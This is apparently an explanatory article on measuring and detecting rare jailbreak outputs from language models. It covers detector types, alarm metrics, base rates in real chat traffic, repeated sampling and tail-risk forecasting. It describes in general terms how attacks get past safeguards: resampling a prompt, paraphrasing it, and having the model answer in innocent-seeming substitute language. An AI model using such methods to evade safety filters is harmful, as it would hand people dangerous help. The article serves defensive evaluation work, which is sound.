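# Detecting jailbreak outputs from large language models when harmful completions are rare

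## What a jailbreak output is and what a detector decides

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by generating text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or chemical weapons. A *jailbreak attempt* is a prompt or conversation meant to make a model give help it was trained to refuse, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A *jailbreak output* is a response in which the model gives that harmful help. Well-trained models produce these outputs rarely and unpredictably, so catching them means finding a few harmful responses among many harmless ones. A *detector* is a system that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

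The word "jailbreak" can mean either an attempt or the output it produces. Anthropic, in a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, uses it for unusual ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper primer of November 2026, also defines a jailbreak as an attempt. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, defines the technique by its aim of getting output that the model should withhold. The difference affects counting, because a hundred attempts may yield three jailbreak outputs or none. A detector that catches all hundred attempts does not identify which of them, if any, produced a jailbreak output.

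### Why the same prompt can fail and then work

Models learn to refuse through training. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then tune it on instructions paired with suitable answers, and use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make the kinds of response people prefer more likely. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) describes these as the typical methods. Some training examples specifically teach refusal. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a set of 82,728 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and 78,706 harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Without the harmless requests, a model could learn to refuse requests just because they are oddly phrased.

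Training makes a model likely to refuse prompts that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't add a rule that blocks responses, and the model still tends to follow instructions. Kumari describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between the tendency to refuse and the tendency to follow instructions.

The same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and harmful help on another because the response is generated partly by chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature rescales the scores behind the probabilities. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. If the openings that lead to a refusal hold 97% of the probability and those that lead to harmful help hold 3%, about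 three in a hundred responses to that prompt will be harmful.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, build this randomness into their definition. For a prompt $P$ and a harmful goal $G$, the quantity that matters is

$$\Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}\right],$$

where $R$ is a response drawn from the model and JUDGE is the person, rule or model that decides whether $R$ fulfils $G$. An attacker looks for the prompt that makes this probability as large as possible. Its value for one given prompt is that prompt's *elicitation probability*, and nothing forces it to be zero or one.

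How often the verdict changes is harder to measure. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and used a language model to label all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial answer or full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts received more than one label over their twenty runs. That range overstates the effect of random sampling. At temperature zero, where changing the seed should make no difference, 5 to 12% of prompts still changed label, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and to noise in the judge. At temperature 1.0, with only the seed varying, the figure was 13 to 24%. These percentages also count a change from refusal to a partial answer the same as a change to a full answer, and labels changed most often on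 requests for copyrighted text, where it is least clear what the model should refuse. Larsen used plain requests and fairly small models, so the percentages may not apply to a large commercial model under attack, though the mechanism is the same.

### Three jobs under one name

People use "jailbreak detection" for at least three jobs. The first is detecting an attempt, which means judging what the user is doing. The second is detecting a harmful response, which means judging what the model wrote. The third is detecting a successful attack, which requires judging both whether the user tried to get round the safeguards and whether the model gave the help. Four cases show how these jobs differ.

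| Case | Attempt? | Harmful response? | Successful attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in disguise, refused | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful request in disguise, answered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain harmful request, answered | By intent yes, by wording no | Yes | Only if plain asking counts as an attack |
| Harmless request in attack-like wording, answered | No, though it looks like one | No | No |

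A jailbreak output is a response in which the model answers a harmful request, however the request is worded. Harmful help given in reply to a blunt question also counts.

Tools built to spot jailbreak attempts can miss most harmful requests that are stated plainly. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested detectors that receive only the prompt, using harmful requests with and without attack wording. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, flagged about 80% of the harmful prompts with attack wording and 0.2% of those without it. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged about 55% and 5%. GPT-4, instructed only to sort prompts into harmful and benign, flagged about 87% of each and raised false alarms on 1.5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Both specialised tools also did poorly at telling harmful content from harmless when the prompts contained attack wording.

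A detector with that profile responds mostly to the disguise, which is a problem if a buyer takes "jailbreak detection" to mean detection of harmful help. Its makers could fairly reply that they built it to detect disguise, an objection that Mariaccia and colleagues anticipate. The tests date from early 2025, so current versions may behave differently.

Judging only whether a response is harmful doesn't show whether the model refused, because a harmless response may or may not be a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. Declining to discuss violence and supplying the right command are both harmless responses. The paper's moderation tool therefore judges separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused.

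*TuCo* (2025) tries to predict whether a prompt will jailbreak the model before the model writes any tokens. Its test puts prompts that jailbreak the model in one class and all other prompts, including refused attacks and ordinary requests, in the other. The score is the share of successful jailbreaks caught while mislabelling no more than 5% of the other prompts. A detector that only recognised attack wording would do badly on this test if the model refused most of the attacks.

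### What a detector has to work with

A detector that receives only the prompt can act before the model writes anything, but it cannot distinguish an attack the model will refuse from one it will answer. If the same prompt brings a refusal on one run and harmful help on another, the detector gives it the same score both times. At best, that score estimates the elicitation probability. Prompt detectors are also vulnerable to paraphrase because, as Luo and Gowda note, rewording a request can change the surface patterns they rely on while keeping its intent. A harmful aim may also emerge only over several turns, none of them alarming alone, so Wang and colleagues distinguish detectors that assess a single prompt or response from those that assess the whole session.

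A detector that receives only the response can at least base its decision on what the model did. Luo and Gowda choose this setting because outside auditors often have only the response. Such a detector can miss harm that is recognizable only alongside the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, that attackers got models to answer in substitute language that seems innocent to anyone who has not seen the request.

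Their remedy was an exchange detector, which assesses the prompt and response together as the response is generated. Human testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system, which used separate detectors for prompts and responses. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance. At the older rate, one would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and if they turned up independently, testers would find two or fewer about one time in five. The two systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this difference is unimportant. The reason for expecting the exchange detector to do better is stronger than this evidence that it did. It also cost about 50% more to run.

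Even the full exchange can leave out the deciding fact. Anthropic points out that breaking into a computer system may be a crime or an authorised security test, depending on who is doing it and with whose permission. A transcript often leaves out both details or includes only the user's claims about them.

The last source of evidence is inside the model. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes text, and a *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the simplest form, a linear probe that averages over tokens:

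$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j.$$

Here $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, $w$ is a set of learned weights and $n$ is the length of the text. The result is one score. A plain average can hide a short harmful passage in a long response. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 980 score 0, the average is only 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues instead train their probe on averages over a short sliding window, mainly to prevent an entire exchange from being flagged because of one high-scoring token. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

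They do require access to those activations, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high probe accuracy indicates that the information is present in the activations, while low accuracy may mean either that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) adds that a probe may pick up a correlation that the model does not use. For example, if most of the harmful examples in a training set concern chemistry, a probe trained to detect harm may detect chemistry instead.

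### Counting the alarms

Whatever its input, a detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Take an invented batch of 1,000 responses of which 10 are jailbreak outputs, according to a judge whose labels are, for now, correct. (Judges disagree about what counts as harmful, which is a problem of its own.) At some threshold the detector might do this:

| | Jailbreak output | Harmless response | Total |
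|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 correct alarms | 20 false alarms | 28 |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 970 correctly passed | 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of responses that are jailbreak outputs, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The share of prompts or conversations can be quite different, so the unit matters. The *detection rate*, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of jailbreak outputs that raise an alarm, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that raise an alarm, here 20 of 990, or about 2%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8 of 28, or about 29%. The *flag rate* is the share of all responses that raise an alarm, here 28 of 1,000, or 2.8%.

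Moving the threshold changes all of these except the base rate. A threshold together with the detection rate and false-alarm rate it gives is an *operating point*. Three possible ones for the same imaginary detector:

| Threshold | Correct alarms | False alarms | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 50% | 0.4% | 56% | 0.9% |
| Middle | 8 | 20 | 80% | 2.0% | 29% | 2.8% |
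| Low | 9 | 90 | 90% | 9.1% | 9% | 9.9% |

Anthropic describes the same trade-off as a "safety margin". For Claude Fable 5, it widened the margin, accepting that the detectors would block more legitimate requests so it could be more confident that they would catch harmful ones.

Of the four measures that change, only the flag rate can be measured on live traffic without knowing which responses were harmful, so developers often tune detectors to it. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange detector so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. A low flag rate means that the detector affects few ordinary users, but it is not evidence of a high detection rate, because a detector that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero.

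*Attack success rate* is the share of attempted harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. With a detector in place, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model produces the harmful content and the detector lets the exchange through. Refusals by the model and alarms from the detector both lower the rate, so a weak detector can appear effective when the model refuses nearly everything.

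The choice of positive case changes the table as much as the threshold does. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 responses came from attacks, and the model refused 90 of them. The other 10 are the jailbreak outputs. A detector that flags all 100 and nothing else makes no mistakes if the positive case is an attack. When it is scored on jailbreak outputs instead, its detection rate is still 100%, but 90 of its 100 alarms are false.

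## How rare harmful completions are, and per what

The imaginary batch in the last section had 10 jailbreak outputs in 1,000 responses, a base rate of 1%. Suppose those responses came from 100 prompts, sampled ten times each. The share of prompts that produced at least one jailbreak output could then be anywhere from 1%, if one prompt produced all ten, to 10%, if ten prompts produced one each. A claim that jailbreak outputs are rare therefore needs a unit, and people use at least four: the response, the prompt, the attack campaign and the conversation.

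A prompt's elicitation probability, written $p$ from here on, is the probability that a single response to it is harmful. Each response is either harmful or not, so estimating $p$ takes many responses to the same prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many prompts have a $p$ above zero but below 0.01, including jailbreak attempts that models usually refuse.

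The base rate per response is the average of $p$ over all prompts, weighted by how often people send each one.

### Several samples of the same prompt

Under the *any-of-k rule*, an evaluator samples $k$ responses to a prompt and counts the prompt as successful if at least one response is harmful. Each response is harmless with probability $1-p$. If the samples are independent, all $k$ are harmless with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one harmful response is

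$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Three samples reveal the failure 87.5% of the time when $p = 0.5$, but only 3% of the time when $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, an evaluator needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The formula applies when the software draws fresh responses to an unchanged prompt, which excludes sampling near temperature zero, where repeated responses are nearly identical, and attacks that rewrite the prompt between tries, because each version has its own $p$.

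Real test sets mix prompts of very different strength. Take 100 prompts, of which 10 have $p = 0.5$ and 90 have $p = 0.005$. The expected number that the any-of-k rule counts as successful is:

| Samples per prompt | From the 10 strong prompts | From the 90 weak prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 35.5 | 45.5 |

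The total nearly doubles between one sample and three, then rises by fewer than two prompts between three and five. Growth slows because nearly all the strong prompts have already produced a jailbreak output. All 100 prompts can produce one, but 88 have not done so after five samples, so an evaluator who stopped there might wrongly think the total was levelling off at about 12. Each further sample adds about 0.4 of a prompt, and the additions shrink only slowly.

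After $k$ samples, the expected gain from one more is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^k$, which never rises as $k$ grows, whatever the individual probabilities are. A flattening curve therefore doesn't show that an evaluator has found most of the vulnerable prompts.

Luo and Gowda drew between one and five responses per prompt from several small models. They saw diminishing returns and concluded that moderate sampling often reveals most "practically observable" harmful behaviour, so they recommend about three samples. Their result fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a mixture like the one above. The word "practically" is partly justified, because an auditor limited to five samples will seldom see a failure that happens once in 200 tries. However, a public service that receives the same prompt thousands of times will produce that failure regularly.

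*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule, counting a prompt as successful only if all $k$ attempts succeed, which gives an expected rate of $\mathbb{E}[p^k]$. In the mixed example with $k = 3$, that is 1.25 prompts in 100, compared with 10.1 under the any-of-k rule. Papers can report either figure as an attack success rate. The any-of-k rule makes sense if the attacker needs the information only once, while the all-of-k rule measures how reliable an attack is.

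The number of samples can change which attack looks stronger. Suppose attack A has $p = 0.5$ on 10 of 100 prompts and never works on the rest, while attack B has $p = 0.03$ on all 100. With one sample per prompt, A succeeds on 5 prompts on average and B on 3. With five samples, A succeeds on 9.7 and B on 14.1. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal in practice, where the order of two attacks depended on the number and arrangement of attempts.

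The judge's mistakes also accumulate under the any-of-k rule. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a prompt that never produces harm still has a 63% chance of counting as successful after 100 samples. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when responses were checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. The manual figure suggests that many of the extra successes were real. The paper does not establish how many were an effect of heavy sampling, such as incoherent text that the judge counted as harmful.

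### Campaigns and traffic

An attack campaign is everything one attacker sends in pursuit of a goal, and it succeeds if any response gives the harmful help. For a campaign that takes one response from each of $n$ prompts, Jones and colleagues call the chance of success the *aggregate risk*:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

An attacker who sends each of the 100 prompts in the mixed example once succeeds 99.9% of the time, but one who picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times succeeds only 45% of the time. Both campaigns collect 100 responses, of which 5.45 are harmful on average, so the average rate per response isn't enough to predict whether a campaign will succeed. Repeating one prompt usually means repeating a weak one, which produces few or no harmful responses, and occasionally means repeating a strong one, which produces about 50.

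Most traffic is not part of any campaign. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models a stream in which each prompt is harmful with probability $p_h$ and otherwise benign, and assumes that benign prompts never produce a jailbreak output. If each harmful prompt is a fresh, random one with average success probability $\theta$, the base rate per prompt in the stream is $p_h\theta$. The chance of at least one jailbreak output in $N$ prompts is then

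$$1-(1-p_h\theta)^N.$$

The paper treats repeated attempts at a single harmful request as a separate case, for the reason that the two campaigns illustrate.

Now suppose that one conversation in 1,000 consists of a prompt from the mixed example, sent once, and that the rest are harmless. The same model then has all of these rates:

| Unit | What the evaluator counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One response to each of the 100 attack prompts | 5.5% |
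| Prompt | Any harmful response in 5 samples | 11.9% |
| Prompt | Any harmful response in 100 samples | 45% |
| Campaign | Any harmful response when the attacker sends all 100 prompts once | 99.9% |
| Conversation | Ordinary traffic with one attack per 1,000 conversations | 0.0055% |

The highest figure is about 18,000 times the lowest. A detector that runs on all traffic encounters harmful completions at a rate like the one in the last row, but researchers usually test detectors on data like those in the rows above it.

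### Counts from real traffic

No developer appears to have published a human-confirmed base rate of jailbreak outputs in a frontier model's ordinary traffic. Anthropic's exchange detector flagged 0.05% of production traffic, but that figure counts all alarms, whether or not they were correct. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) say that providers' own traffic would give the most accurate test of a detector, but that privacy restrictions rule it out in practice. They instead assembled a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries. Jailbreaks make up 17% of the dataset because of how many examples they collected, so this share is not an estimate of how common jailbreaks are.

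Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million conversations, by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats. One automatic toxicity classifier flagged 3.9% of the chatbot's turns, and another flagged 5.2%. At least one of them flagged 6.6% of the turns, but only 2.5% were flagged by both.

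These figures are based on flags for toxic language. Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the flags are not mainly errors. But toxicity is a poor measure of whether a model gave help it was trained to refuse. Polite instructions for making a weapon, for example, may contain no toxic language. Of the user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 89% were sexual.

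*WildChat* also has figures for known jailbreak prompts, which are closer to a count of jailbreak outputs. Its users pasted in seven well-known prompts 9,845 times, and at least one classifier flagged between 16% and 71% of the responses, depending on the prompt. That makes about 5,100 flagged responses, compared with roughly 170,000 flagged chatbot turns in the whole collection. The uses of these prompts were not independent, since the most common one appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

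Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 5% of them. For individual models, they call a conversation an attempt if the tool flagged a user's message and a success if it flagged a model's message. Dividing their counts in two ways gives:

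| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes | Successes per conversation | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 21.6% | 95% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 2.7% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 1.5% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 1.2% | 54% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 0.2% | 6% |

The base rate of harmful completions per conversation depends on a model's users as well as on the model. The larger Vicuna model's rate per conversation is eight times the smaller one's, but their rates per attempt are fairly close. Most of the gap comes from the users, who sent flagged messages in 23% of conversations with the larger model and 3% of those with the smaller. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo show the same effect. Their rates per conversation are close enough for chance to explain the difference, but GPT-4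 had a much lower rate per attempt and received about twice as many attempts.

The "attempt" and "success" columns contain moderation flags, which don't establish that a jailbreak was attempted or succeeded. Zheng and colleagues found many potentially harmful conversations that the moderation tool had missed, so the true number of harmful conversations may be higher than the number flagged. The number of jailbreak outputs could still be lower, because some of the models had no safety training to bypass and much of the flagged text was sexual.

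*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six collections into 2.2 million conversations. It counts a jailbreak as successful when the toxicity scores of both the user and the model exceed 0.5, which happened in 36,288 conversations, or 1.6%. In another 3.3%, only the user's score exceeded 0.5. These are again flags, and about nine-tenths of the conversations come from *WildChat* and *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, so the result is hardly independent of the earlier ones. The method would also classify an exchange as normal if a user asked politely for dangerous instructions and the model politely supplied them.

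The best recent figures come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026), which covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A GPT-5 model graded the last assistant turn of each conversation against written definitions of disallowed content. The table compares the results for GPT-5.4 with its failure rates on "challenging prompts", which OpenAI selects because earlier models failed on them.

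| Category | Production traffic, per 100,000 assistant turns | Challenging prompts, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0 |

The two wrongdoing categories are the closest to jailbreak outputs, because they cover responses in which the model complies with requests about violent or illegal conduct. If no turn falls into both, they add up to 27 per 100,000 turns, or about one in 3,700. The corresponding total for GPT-5, the earliest of the four models, was 66 per 100,000.

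No fixed factor converts the failure rate on challenging test prompts into the rate in production. For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the challenging prompts is about 180 times its rate in production. For non-violent wrongdoing, its recorded failure rate on the challenging prompts was zero, but it still failed in production. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, violent wrongdoing in production fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 turns, while failures on the challenging prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

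These counts still depend on model graders, which Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated but may be imperfect. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000 to a category, almost as much as the whole figure for non-violent wrongdoing. The sample also leaves out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments, API traffic and users who do not share their data for model improvement. Someone planning a crime has reason to prefer some of those channels. Because the counts are per assistant turn, the rate per conversation could be several times higher if harmful turns are scattered, or only a little higher if they cluster in a few long conversations.

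Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the system's instructions during those weeks.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes a search that did not cover customer traffic. Anthropic used a model to search the human side of the contractor chats for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attack testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. We can learn little from this about harmful responses that the model missed, because it searched for attempts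 and staff read only flagged transcripts. We also can't calculate a rate per conversation, because the 133 million total counts exchanges, and a transcript can contain many of them.

Outsiders can use public chat data to roughly estimate rates of undesirable behaviour in production. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models write a new final response to each of about 100,000 *WildChat* conversations. The rates of undesirable behaviour in these responses were within about a factor of three of the production rates on average, although the conversations were two to three years old. Predictions were much worse for behaviour tied to tools and long tasks, which *WildChat* hardly contains.

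Under the any-of-k formula, a sample of 100,000 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of responses, as Sheahan and Carroll note. The chance is about 10% for a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses. For risks that are both rare and severe, OpenAI rates traditional, purpose-built evaluations above simulations based on traffic.

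## Measuring harm rates too small to observe directly

Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 responses to one prompt and finds nothing harmful. The prompt's elicitation probability $p$ may be zero, but it may also be 0.002, because a prompt with that probability still gives 1,000 harmless responses in a row about 14% of the time. Evaluators usually report such a result as an upper bound, the value of $p$ that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for small $p$ gives

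$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so 1,000 harmless responses give a 95% upper bound of 0.003. The same equation gives the cost of seeing a failure. At $p = 0.0001$, a 95% chance of at least one harmful response takes about 30,000 samples.

Measuring the harm rate $p$ takes far more samples than observing one failure. With $n$ samples, the relative standard error of a plain count is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an estimate with a 10% error requires about 100 harmful responses, or a million samples at $p = 0.0001$. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate that measuring a probability of one in a billion takes about $10^{11}$ samples.

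The bound applies only to what the evaluator sampled. If 30,000 responses to one prompt are all harmless, that prompt's $p$ is probably below 0.0001. If the evaluator instead takes one response to each of 30,000 prompts from live traffic, the same bound applies to the average over that traffic, so one prompt in 10,000 could still produce a harmful response every time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much harm a test can miss when it samples only one response per prompt. They gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

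| Model | One response, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the rise may come from the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over repeated samples. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge mislabels fewer than one harmless response in 10,000, at least among Olmo's refusals. The right-hand column required 3.1 million responses per model, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer.

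### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues wanted to use a test of a few hundred prompts to predict how vulnerable the worst of many thousands would be. Their four-step method requires an estimate of $p$ for each test prompt, but the test doesn't have to produce a harmful response.

1. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. A $p$ of 0.0001 becomes −2.22, 0.01 becomes −1.53 and 0.5 becomes 0.37. The score rises with $p$ and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between zero and one.
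2. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
3. Fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test.
4. For $n$ prompts at deployment, find the score that only one prompt in $n$ should exceed. This is the $Q$ that solves $\log(1/n) = aQ + b$. Converting $Q$ back gives the forecast, $p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$.

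Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the line puts the top 1% at $p = 10^{-4}$ and the top 0.1% at $p = 10^{-3}$. Then $\log_{10} p$ goes from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to −2.25 and then −1.69, so the forecast for $p$ is about 0.006 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.02 for the worst of 100,000. An evaluator who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

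The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the tail is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues chose that family partly by analogy with how language models' training error falls with more computing. The analogy makes the line plausible, but its fit has to be checked against data.

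The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. These models are now outdated, so the results are evidence about the method, not about the risk from any current model.

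The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which lets ordinary prompts determine the shape of the tail. Its average error was 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The straight-line method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

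Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 fell within one order of magnitude of the truth, compared with 72% of forecasts across all their settings. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, since the close forecasts were off by at most one. Many of those misses may not matter in practice, because a forecast of $10^{-12}$ for a true value of $10^{-8}$ counts as an error of four orders of magnitude even though both values are tiny.

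Most of these values of $p$ were substitutes for the probability of a jailbreak output. For each substance, Jones and colleagues chose one sentence containing harmful information and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. The calculation takes one pass through the model and no sampling, but it needs the model's token probabilities. It also leaves out every other output that would give the same help, so the result can be far below the real $p$.

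A smaller experiment came closer to measuring the real quantity. The researchers drew 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful answer. This method needs only prompts and responses. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, while using the worst prompt in the test as the forecast gave 0.47, a factor of about 3. Part of the improvement over the main experiment comes from the narrower range of estimates, since the smallest estimate above zero with 100 samples is 0.01, which makes errors of several orders of magnitude unlikely. The keyword count can also include responses that give no useful help.

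The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. An attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal breaks that assumption, and even innocent changes of wording can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each StrongREJECT request, without trying to disguise it. For a subset of 100 requests, they drew 100 responses per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when each was replaced by the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. A forecast based on the original wordings would have greatly underestimated the risk from those paraphrases.

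### Sampling from an altered model

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from prompts that an evaluator has tested to prompts that nobody has tested yet. *Importance sampling* deals with a different difficulty, that of measuring a very small $p$ for a single prompt. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the original model gives response $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the altered model gives it with probability $Q(x)$, the estimate from $k$ responses is

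$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 if not. The ratio $P/Q$ is the response's *weight*. If the altered model produces a response 5,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts for 1/5,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

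An imaginary model has only three possible responses to a prompt: a refusal and two harmful answers. The true probability $p$ that it gives a harmful answer is 0.0001. Both altered models below give a harmful answer half the time.

| Response | Original | Balanced alteration | Weight | Lopsided alteration | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 | 0.00004 |
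| Harmful answer B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

A batch of 500 responses from the balanced model contains about 250 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimated harm rate is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001$, with a relative standard error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling from the original model would need about five million responses to match that precision.

The lopsided model also gives about 250 harmful responses in 500, but in 95% of batches all of them are answer A, and the estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In most of the remaining batches, B appears once. That single response adds $0.8/500 = 0.0016$, which raises the estimate to about 16 times the true value. The estimate is still right on average, but an evaluator with one batch will almost always get a wrong estimate.

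Yang and colleagues separate these two influences on the error. In the notation used here, their formula for the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p^2}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

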